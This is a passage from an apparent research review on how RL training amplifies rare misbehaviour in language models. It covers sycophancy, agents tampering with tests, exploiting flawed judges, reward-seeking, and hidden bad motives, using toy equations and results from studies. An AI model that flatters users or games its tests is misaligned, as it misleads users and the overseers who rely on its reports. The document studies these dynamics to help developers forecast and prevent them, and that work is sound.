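Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀. The size of the rise also depends on the starting model. With m₁ = 3 and m₀ = 1, the odds that a model agrees with false beliefs roughly triple, which raises the rate of agreement from 10% to 25% in one model but only from 0.1% to 0.3% in another.

This is one way size could matter even when developers use the same grader. A larger model that knows the facts may start with a very low p, which leaves RLHF little to amplify. Knowledge does not lower p in the same way for questions of opinion, which may be part of why agreement with opinions can rise while factual sycophancy falls.

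The direction can also reverse as optimization gets stronger. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false belief. The other half correct it, and each of these scores 0.5. Almost all of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in a hundred is so persuasive that it scores 5.

| Strength of optimization | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Weak (β = 2) | 46% |
| Moderate (β = 1) | 60% |
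| Strong (β = 0.5) | 99% |

Corrections score higher on average, so weak optimization slightly reduces sycophancy. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the rare persuasive answers until they dominate. The share of sycophantic answers changes continuously, but someone who saw only the first two rows would wrongly forecast that it would keep falling.

Shapira and colleagues measured how much a grader's scores favored agreement and found that this predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Developers could make the same measurement before training. It would predict the next model's sycophancy better than parameter count would, provided they checked the highest-scoring answers as well as the average.

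### How much size explains

Models of similar size can behave very differently. On the 2022 philosophy questions, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) measured agreement of 59.7% for Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters and 84% for Qwen 3 with 32 billion. Some of that gap may come from Gemma's strong habit of choosing option A. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose A would score exactly 50%, and that score would not show that it was independent of the user. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how strongly social cues in a prompt affect a model, also found that sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model it tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive.

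Size matters more when the models compared differ widely in size. In the comparison of 56 models, where the largest had about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, size and its interaction with tuning accounted for a little over a third of the variation in resistance to false claims. Model family and tuning on its own explained some of the rest, but about 40% of the variation remained unexplained.

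Few of these curves have enough points to show whether a trend is smooth. SYCON Bench has three sizes of Qwen, two of Llama and one of Gemma. The comparison of 56 models has fewer than four matched sizes per family on average. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size in small models that process images, but its p-value of 0.002 corresponds to only six models. The debate results for Qwen (0.83, 3.65 and 4.90 turns) fit either a gradual rise or a sudden jump somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters. To tell these apart, researchers would need to train several more sizes in that range with the same recipe, ideally more than once each.

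The best-supported trend is that larger tuned models hold on to correct answers more firmly. Agreement with users' opinions rose with size or capability in some model families but not in OpenAI's base models, and post-training can raise it a great deal without a change in size. Power-seeking appears to rise too, but the evidence is limited to a moderate correlation in text games and a few stated preferences. Hardly any studies plot deception against model size. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise concludes that researchers still know too little about how capability scores relate to safety.

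A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed can therefore expect some forms of factual sycophancy to decline with size. But changing the recipe between releases can outweigh the effect of size, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

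## How reinforcement learning makes a rare tendency common

RL can turn a habit that a model shows once in a thousand answers into one it shows nearly every time. In the simplest case, the change is easy to calculate and perfectly smooth, but nearly all of the training it takes happens before the habit is common enough for anyone to notice.

### A choice between two options

Suppose a coding agent can either solve a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always works. Geodesic, an alignment research group, uses these success rates in a post on toy models of RL. If a pass earns one point, tampering earns 0.2 points more on average. Call this advantage Δ, and let p be the probability that the agent tampers.

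The agent's leaning toward each option is a number called a logit, z₁ for tampering and z₂ for honesty. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

The log-odds of tampering, L, are then z₁ − z₂.

Policy gradient, the basic method of RL, moves the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Geodesic derives the size of each move. A logit changes in proportion to the probability of its option multiplied by that option's advantage over the average reward. Tampering beats the average by Δ(1 − p), and honesty falls short of it by Δp, so

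dz₁/dt = p · Δ(1 − p)

dz₂/dt = −(1 − p) · Δp

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the speed of the log-odds:

dL/dt = 2Δp(1 − p)

A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

While the probability p of tampering is small, the speed at which it grows depends on p squared. One factor of p arises because the agent has to try tampering before the grader can reward it. The other comes from the softmax, since a given rise in log-odds adds little probability to an option that starts with a tiny probability.

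A simpler equation, the logistic, has only one factor of p:

dp/dt = Δp(1 − p)

Here the log-odds rise at a constant rate Δ. The idealized RL formula given earlier, which multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), follows the same curve as the penalty weakens, with 1/β in place of time.

In the table, both equations start at p = 0.001 with Δ = 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, a unit of time is roughly one update.

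| Rate of tampering | Time under policy gradient | Time under the logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,262 | 12 |
| 10% | 2,499 | 24 |
| 50% | 2,532 | 35 |
| 90% | 2,565 | 46 |

Under policy gradient, tampering takes about 2,530 units to reach 50% but only about 66 to go from 10% to 90%. Under the logistic, it takes about 35 units to reach 50% and about 22 to go from 10% to 90%. Both curves are smooth, and the reward advantage never changes. But under policy gradient, tampering appears to be absent for a long time and then quickly become common, while under the logistic it appears to rise steadily.

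### What a series of tests would show

Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 100 units and measure the tampering rate precisely. Under policy gradient, they would find 1.2% at 2,300 units, 2.2% at 2,400, 10% at 2,500 and 95% at 2,600. If they tested only every 500 units, they would see the rate go from half a percent to 10%, then to nearly 100%.

They could still forecast the takeover if they knew which equation applied. While p is small, the policy-gradient equation makes 1/p fall in a straight line:

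1/p ≈ 1/p₀ − 2Δt

where p₀ is the starting rate. In the example, 1/p starts at 1,000 and falls by 0.4 per unit, so it would reach zero at about 2,500 units. Developers who measured 0.1% at the start and 0.2% at 1,250 units could draw the line and get the date nearly right. If they instead drew a straight line through the log-odds, which is the correct method for the logistic, they would expect tampering to reach 50% at about 12,400 units, almost five times too late. The log-odds are a good scale for seeing that a rare behavior is becoming less rare, but under policy gradient they accelerate.

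Such low rates are also hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 responses would contain about 10 cases at a rate of 0.1% and about 20 at 0.2%, and chance alone can produce much of that difference.

The starting rate matters much more under policy gradient than under the logistic equation. If tampering starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the logistic takes only about 12 units longer to reach one half, while policy gradient takes about 25,000 units instead of 2,532. Making a bad habit ten times rarer before RL could therefore keep it from becoming common in a run of ordinary length, or could barely delay it, depending on which equation is closer to the truth.

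Real training is more complicated than either equation. A language model has no separate logit for tampering, and its shared weights affect many behaviors at once. For a two-way choice on a single prompt, the policy-gradient equation keeps its form, but the 2 is replaced by a measure of how far the update moves the log-odds, which can change during training. Updates also come from a limited sample of answers, so chance affects the outcome, especially while tampering is rare.

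There is some evidence that developers find this kind of equation useful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters and uses

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

to predict from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning how RL will change it. Here π is a probability, like p above. The report compares the predicted gains with those that RL produced. A test on gains in performance supports the general form, but it does not show that a rare bad habit would follow the same curve.

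According to the same report, Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. A habit that appeared in one attempt in a million would have turned up about 100 times, and the grader could have rewarded it each time.

Some algorithms also amplify small differences in score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Suppose one answer in a group of eight involves tampering and the other seven receive identical scores. The tampering answer's advantage is about 2.6, whether it scores 0.2 points higher than the others or 0.002. Usually the other answers differ in quality too, which weakens the effect. While a habit is very rare, most groups contain no example of it, so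 its frequency still stays nearly flat for a long time.

### Why the average reward hides the change

Developers usually train on many environments at once. An environment is a kind of task with its own grader, such as fixing bugs in one code library. The main chart for such a run shows the average reward over all the environments.

Suppose tampering adds 0.2 points to the reward in one environment out of 200 and has no effect in the others. If the agent goes from never tampering in that environment to always tampering, its average reward across all 200 rises by 0.2/200, or 0.001, for example from 0.700 to 0.701. If each update uses 1,000 pass-or-fail answers, chance alone shifts each update's average by about 0.014, roughly 14 times as much.

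As with a rare token in the pretraining loss, the average reward may rise smoothly throughout. A separate chart for the one environment would show a rise from 0.8 to 1.0, but this would look like success, because an agent that got better at fixing bugs could produce the same rise as one that learned to tamper. Telling them apart requires measuring how often the agent tampers.

The habit may also carry over to environments where it earns no reward. The reward charts for those environments would then stay flat while the agent's behavior in them changed.

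### Traits that the reward does not target

A tendency can also spread without earning reward itself, if it tends to occur in the same answers as something the grader rewards. Starting in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) argue in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that RL does something similar to language models. They define a trait as a property of a model's answers, and say a trait hitchhikes if RL makes it more or less common even though the reward does not explicitly target it.

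Their mathematics is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Give every answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it is flattering and 0 if it is not. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The first term, selection, is the covariance between ω and s. It is positive when the update favors answers that have the trait. The second term, transmission, covers changes in an answer's own score. It is zero if the score depends only on the text, as it does for flattery.

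For example, suppose that of every 100 answers a model gives, 30 are correct and sound confident, 20 are correct and sound hesitant, 10 are wrong and sound confident, and 40 are wrong and sound hesitant. The confident share is 40%. An update then makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The confident share becomes 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or 44%, although the grader checked only for correctness. If training continued this way until every answer was correct, the share would reach 60% and stop, because 60% of the correct answers were confident to begin with.

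Shapira and colleagues' formula for the effect of human feedback on sycophancy is a special case of the selection term, with ω = exp(r/β)/Z and each agreeing answer scored as 1. The policy-gradient equation is another special case, in which the update is very small and the grader rewards the trait.

Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its reward, and a trait that could be correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, traits correlated with high quality became more common and traits correlated with low quality became rarer. Because the trait itself had no effect on the reward, these changes were due to hitchhiking.

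They then trained a small but real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as another person's suggestion of answer D, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct answer. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then tested the model on 512 separate questions with wrong hints. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

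After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, hardly responded to wrong hints. With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time. The result changed from almost no sycophancy to almost total sycophancy somewhere between 25% and 50% hint accuracy. The experiment tested no accuracies in between, so the change could be sharp or fairly gradual.

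Following hints may not have been a hitchhiker here. The grader did not check whether the model agreed with the hint, but a model that is bad at arithmetic can earn a lot of reward by copying hints that are right 90% of the time. That makes the result more like the tampering example than like the foxes' ears.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on grade-school math problems. The features are patterns of activity extracted by a separate tool. Before training, five were more active in correct answers, five were less active in them, and five showed almost no relation to correctness. During training, the first group generally became more active and the second less active. Most of the change happened within the first 3 to 5 of the 20 updates, although the share of correct answers kept improving after that.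 A trait can therefore finish changing while the reward is still rising, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

In both experiments, the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. For sycophancy, the final estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change, and for the internal features, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98. This close match is partly expected, because the equation is true by algebra as long as the trait's score is fixed and the update does not create answers that previously had zero probability. The experiments show that researchers can estimate the equation's terms well from a modest number of samples. To keep the scores of the internal features fixed, the team had to freeze the part of the network where it measured them, which would often be impractical in a full training run.

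The equation also accounts for changes only after they have happened. Calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so, as Soubki and colleagues say, nobody can use the formula alone to forecast the next thousand updates. A forecast would need a further assumption about how the covariance changes during training. The covariance shrinks in the confident-answer example as the wrong answers disappear, but it grows for most of the wait in the tampering example.

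### When a habit works in many environments

Some habits are useful in only one environment, such as knowing that a certain code library never checks dates. Reward-seeking could be useful in nearly all of them, because a model can try to work out what each grader rewards wherever it is trained. In *Physics of RL*, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, builds a toy model to work out when such a general habit beats habits that are useful in only one environment.

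Meinke divides all attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about the reward and those where it relies on a skill specific to the environment. Training changes three things in each environment: how often the model reasons about reward, how well it does when it does so, and how well it does otherwise. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. What the model learns in one environment partly carries over to others, especially similar ones.

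In a single environment, reward-seeking can become more common than the local skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start, provided that the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it may start level and improve faster. But if reward-seeking is very rare at first, the local skill may reach a perfect score before reward-seeking has spread, and reward-seeking then has no advantage that would make it spread further.

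Training in more environments can change the outcome, because reward-seeking learned in each one adds to reward-seeking in the others. In a simplified case with the numbers from the tampering example, reward-seeking earns 0.2 points more than the local skills until they catch up after 500 units of training, and a tenth of each rise in the log-odds of reward-seeking carries over to every other environment. With N environments trained in parallel, the log-odds rise 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as fast as in a single environment. Reward-seeking has to reach 50% within the 500 units.

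| Starting rate of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42 |
| 0.01% | 492 |
| 0.001% | 4,993 |

Each time the starting rate of reward-seeking drops tenfold, it takes roughly ten times as many environments for reward-seeking to prevail over local skills. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, these thresholds lie almost on a straight line.

Meinke finds a nearly straight boundary of this kind in the fuller model, and calls the number of environments at the boundary the "critical diversity". The pattern held when the simulated environments differed in difficulty, starting rates and similarity to one another, and the slopes were similar under three arrangements of environments. For the pattern to appear, reward-seeking has to offer an advantage on average and carry over at least as well as the local skills do.

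If the boundary exists in real training, a developer who added environments with each new model might see no reward-seeking for several releases and then a great deal in the next one, even if benchmark scores changed smoothly. But the developer could locate the boundary in advance, and so predict the jump, by measuring the starting rate, the advantage and the amount of transfer.

No one has yet tested any of this directly on language models. Meinke lists several assumptions as unrealistic, including that attempts fall into two types, that transfer from different environments simply adds up, and that the two skills are completely separate. A model that got better at programming would presumably also get better at programming for the sake of reward, and Meinke thinks accounting for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The post proposes experiments in which researchers fine-tune a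 model to reason about reward more often, train it on one environment at a time, and check whether the rate follows an S-shaped curve and rises faster when the advantage is larger. They would then train on several environments together and see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting rate.

Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Diverse training should favor all general habits, including careful reasoning and checking one's work. The model predicts more reward-seeking only if reasoning about the grader gives an advantage that those other habits do not. Reward-seeking is also not necessarily harmful. Meinke notes that a reward-seeker might behave well in new situations if it asked itself what a good grader would want there.

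The number of environments also matters when the total amount of training is fixed. Suppose reward-seeking and local skills improve at the same speed when a model trains in a single environment. Suppose also that a fifth of what the model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others, but only a fiftieth of what it learns about local skills does. If developers spread the same training over 100 environments, both improve more slowly in each environment, but reward-seeking improves about seven times as fast as local skills.

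In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Meinke, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predict that at fixed compute, more varied training should favor strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This prediction is part of a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common so that developers can find the source of a bad trait and remove it.

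It helps to separate the pressures for and against a tendency, because a small change in one can reverse the effect of training. Suppose an agent has one general tendency to tamper, which raises its reward by 0.2 points in each of 10 environments and lowers it by 0.01 points in each of the other 190. The gains add up to 2.0 and the losses to 1.9, so training slowly makes tampering more common everywhere. If the developers fix the grader in one of the 10, so that tampering there no longer affects reward, the gains fall to 1.8 and training makes tampering less common, though the average reward barely changes.

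Apollo Research and its co-authors tested their framework on language models using several RL pipelines, so it is better supported than Meinke's earlier model. But even if the framework describes well how traits spread, that does not show that reward-seeking will become dominant in any particular run. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of o3 from one RL run sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

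## Why some training runs acquire a habit and others do not

The policy-gradient equation describes the average update, but each real update is computed from a limited sample of answers. Two runs with the same data, grader and settings can therefore end with different dispositions, even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the initial weights, the order of the data and which answers the model samples.

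If half the runs acquire a habit completely and the rest not at all, the average rate is 50%, but no run is near 50%. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes a split of this kind in agents that learn to solve equations. Under its best training method, six of eight runs succeeded, scoring 0.83 on average on new equations. The stalled runs solved training equations but got stuck in loops on new ones. The paper reports a separate average for the successful runs because the average over all runs is hard to interpret.

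### A habit learned everywhere or nowhere

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how a habit takes hold in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a text puzzle where they could calculate the right choice. The player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. On 5% of chests, the rule has changed and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the message "nothing", so when the key fails, the player can't tell whether it jammed or the rule has changed.

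After k failures with the key, the probability that the rule has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The probability π is 5% at the start, 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 44%. The player should therefore try the key twice and then switch.

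The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched with probability π(k). The models learned to hedge in the same way, favoring the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. RL that rewarded them for getting out of the room within a step limit made them more decisive, changing the figures to 10% and 77%, closer to the best choice in both cases.

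The researchers then made early switching rare in the training games, at seven levels ranging from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures to 1 in 23,000. They ran RL 210 times across these levels and tested each model on nine pairs of obstacle and tool. The model learned to switch for none of the pairs in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In the successful runs, the model seems to have learned one general habit, trying the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

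The scoring could exaggerate this split. A pair counted as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points, so a run that rose 4 points on all nine pairs would count as having learned none. But the cutoff can't explain why some runs moved in the opposite direction. When the games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL reduced the model's small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

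Switching was correct in this puzzle, so the habit the researchers studied was useful rather than misaligned. RL should amplify a rewarded bad habit by the same mechanism, but they did not test that.

### Counting successful groups

In the version of GRPO used here, a group of attempts at one problem has no effect on the model if all of them fail or all succeed. A rare habit therefore gains only from groups in which at least one attempt uses it and succeeds. If each attempt has probability q of doing so, the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one such success is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for violations over a long task. Adding up this chance over all the groups in a planned run gives the expected number of groups with such a success, which researchers can calculate from the base model before RL begins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues defined a run as "taking off"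 if the model learns more than half of the nine pairs, and found that this expected number predicts how often runs take off.

| Expected successful groups | Chance that the run takes off |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 35 | about even |
| 80 | about 9 in 10 |

The count explains why runs with smaller groups took off more often. With the most frequent switch and 102,400 attempts per run, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The hammer can win only on the 5% of chests that have changed, and only about half of these problems allow enough moves to switch after two failures. Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, of which about 640 are suitable, while groups of 256 cover 400 problems, of which about 10 are. If q is 3% on each suitable problem, the model wins with the hammer about 77 times in either case, but those wins fall in about 73 groups of 4 and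 only 10 groups of 256. On the fitted curve, the chance of taking off is 87% with groups of 4 and 10% with groups of 256.

Repeating a problem creates another group, which gives the run another chance to acquire the habit. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs acquired it.

They also retested a level of rarity at which no run had learned to switch, this time with four or eight times the original training budget. Of these 20 runs, 15 learned to switch, and the curve predicted 15.1. The match is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because they fitted the curve to all 400 runs that started from a base model, apparently including these 20. Still, the test shows that when RL seems unable to find a habit, a longer run may be enough.

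The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. The researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways, for a total of 910 runs, and the number of groups always predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. But take-off needed two to three times as many groups at a lower learning rate, and the researchers' combined formula failed for recipes outside the range they had fitted. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 words. The researchers considered a 7-billion-parameter model, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for RL.

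### Similar counts for reward hacking

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a similar count to predict reward hacking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone "{", as a correct answer. To get the expected number of rewarded cases per update for each kind of nonsense, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

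In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest expected number of rewarded cases. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this flaw in only 6 of the 12 runs. The exploit took over after 234 to 804 rewarded answers. A cutoff chosen from the first 24 runs correctly predicted whether the model would exploit the judge in 8 of 9 runs with new judges.

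The runs differed more by design than by chance. The original model produced these strings too rarely to exploit any judge, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples containing them, in different proportions for different seeds. On easy problems, no flaw took over even when the count was high, because most ordinary answers already earned the reward and a nonsense answer gained little over them.

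Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how much repeated runs of one recipe differ. They recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems and defined onset as the first update at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks. Onset varied considerably between repeats, and a model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. So they built a simulator to predict the spread of onset times. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset times for eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average.

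For comparison, predicting the median of five real runs of each recipe from five others gave an average error of 24%. Both methods had exactly zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because hacking never became dominant before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error would be about 27% for this comparison and 13% for the other method. Chance differences between runs are therefore large enough that even five full training runs give only a rough idea of when hacking will take over, although the distribution is fairly predictable.

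### Two clusters across random seeds

Runs can also split into distinct groups without RL. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes, changing only the seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. As model size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average rose more gradually as a growing share of runs landed in the high cluster.

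For example, suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size would see only a single success or failure at each. One time in five, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded, and it would look as if increasing the size had removed the ability.

The odds of success sometimes changed abruptly with model size. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, and the cluster of high scores appeared suddenly at three. The most common score jumped only at a larger size.

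The metric-artifact account does not explain the clusters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, both clusters remained. They also found two clusters in larger models when they measured the average loss on MMLU exam questions. Training 80 large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies of a pretrained Qwen model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the last layers of each copy and trained it further. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others did not. When they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 80 copies relearned how to answer them.

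By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak. A developer who looked only at that loss would not have seen that the copies fell into two groups.

Another of their experiments tests something closer to a disposition, because the training data were consistent with more than one behavior. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim has barked", the first rule gives "Has the dog that can swim barked?" and the second gives "Can the dog that swim has barked?" Most six-layer models followed the first rule every time on such sentences, but some never did. Three-layer models were mostly inconsistent, following the first rule about 70% of the time on average. Greater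 size made models more consistent here, but it did not guarantee which rule they would follow.

### Motives that earn the same reward

A grader has access to a model's actions but usually not its motives. A coding agent might fix a bug to help the user or to score well, and both fixes get the same reward. Geodesic simulated RL in this situation, using the policy-gradient equation with three options: a good motive that succeeds, a bad motive that succeeds equally often in training, and an ineffective approach that fails.

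Call the probabilities of the two successful motives p₁ and p₂. Both have the same advantage A over the average reward, so under the policy-gradient equation the logarithm of their ratio changes at the speed

d ln(p₁/p₂)/dt = A(p₁ − p₂)

If p₁ starts out larger, the right side is positive and the gap keeps widening, even though the grader rewards both motives equally. Suppose the model at first fails 90% of the time, acts on the good motive 6% of the time, and acts on the bad one 4% of the time. Once it succeeds 99% of the time, the good motive accounts for about 92% of its successes, up from 60%.

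If we swap the starting shares, so that the bad motive has 6% and the good one 4%, the success rate rises along exactly the same curve, but the bad motive ends up with the 92%. In a situation unlike training, where the good motive always leads to good behavior and the bad one never does, the first model would behave well about 91% of the time and the second about 8%, and no one could have predicted this difference from their training curves.

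Chance can have the same effect as a head start. In Geodesic's simulations that used a limited sample of answers per update, runs that began with the two motives equal ended with different mixtures, depending on which motive the model sampled early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread. Chance also mattered when the bad option was a hack that earned more reward than honest work. From some starting points, the average update led to honest work within the planned training, but in a few simulated runs the model sampled the hack early and learned it instead.

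Geodesic says that the simulations do not prove that language models behave this way. It also suggests that the bad motive might lose if a scheming model occasionally defects during training, because that motive would then earn slightly less reward than the honest one, breaking the tie between them.

The closest experiment on a real language model is in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026). They taught a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After RL on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. This shows that RL can select a whole character, including its behavior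 on questions outside the training set. However, Bob earned no reward on the training questions, so the experiment did not test what happens when two characters earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the more likely character pulls ahead in the idealized equations, but this has not yet been demonstrated in a language model.

### Predictable odds and a single large run

A model can thus change abruptly in one run even when the odds of that change are predictable across many runs. But developers usually make only one full-size run, and knowing that the odds are even barely helps them predict its outcome.

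Smaller trial runs can easily miss a bad habit. If a recipe produces the habit in one run out of ten, five trial runs will all be free of it 59% of the time. Testing each finished model on thousands of prompts does not fix this, because it gives a precise measurement of that model but no information about how other runs would turn out. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking with four or five runs per condition, warns that error bars calculated from pooled test results can understate the variation between runs. It repeats its main comparisons with each run counted as one observation.

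Small odds also add up over releases. If each of seven releases independently has a 10% chance of acquiring the habit, the chance that at least one does is 52%. The habit would then appear suddenly, with no trend in earlier releases.

Forecasting the odds that a run will acquire a habit is most useful while developers can still change the training setup. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orderings of the same coding problems that were predicted to delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 97% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

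## Recorded abrupt onsets of misbehavior during training

Researchers have recorded several cases in which misbehavior became common within a short stretch of training, or between one model size and the next. In some, a model discovered a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. In others, misbehavior learned on one kind of task spread to situations where it earned no reward. A model can discover a misbehavior at one time and generalize it at another, so a sudden discovery is weak evidence of a sudden spread.

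### Faulty rewards in simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained RL agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine rewards, each close to what a designer would want but wrong in some respect. They trained agents of many sizes on these rewards, spanning two to four orders of magnitude in parameter count, and also scored each agent on the true goal.

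Larger agents did worse on the true goal with five of the nine rewards, and for four of those five, the decline came suddenly at some size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average commute, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Smaller agents merged and slightly slowed the cars behind them. Larger agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left their own passengers stuck.

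The faulty reward gave no useful warning. It rose sharply at the same threshold, so a developer who saw only that number would have thought the larger agent was unusually good. Checking whether the faulty reward was correlated with the true goal would not have helped much either, because in most of the tasks the correlation was positive even for agents that were exploiting the difference between them.

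Average commute time is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create these jumps. Still, merging is close to a yes-or-no act, and the agents' probability of braking might have changed more gradually with size. Pan and colleagues did compare action probabilities, using three detectors to flag agents that differed a lot from a small, trusted agent. Across five tasks, the detectors ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The differences were measured on a continuous scale, but a large one did not reliably indicate a harmful change. Real monitoring would also be harder than this test, because the researchers left out agents whose behavior was ambiguous.

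All four sudden declines occurred as model size increased. The researchers also varied training time on Riverraid, using a reward that penalized jerky movement too little. Larger agents did no worse on the true goal, but with longer training the true score first rose with the faulty reward and then fell while the faulty reward kept rising. Testing a reward across model sizes can therefore miss failures that appear later in training.

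### When language models discover a hack

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed the discovery of a hack by labeling models' answers at every training step. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The models had permission to change the tests, but no prompt suggested that they do so.

Both models went through the same three stages with all five random seeds. For roughly the first 10 steps, they often tried to tamper with the tests but mostly failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, they turned to honest solutions, which also mostly failed because the problems were hard. After about step 25, they went back to tampering, this time successfully, and it dominated the rest of training.

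How sudden the onset looks depends on what the developer counts. Successful hacks were rare until about step 25 and then became dominant. Attempts were common from the first step, so counting them would have revealed the tendency immediately. But the developer would then have seen attempts decline for 15 steps, and might have concluded that training was fixing the problem. The reward would also have been misleading, because its rise after step 25 looks like a model learning to program.

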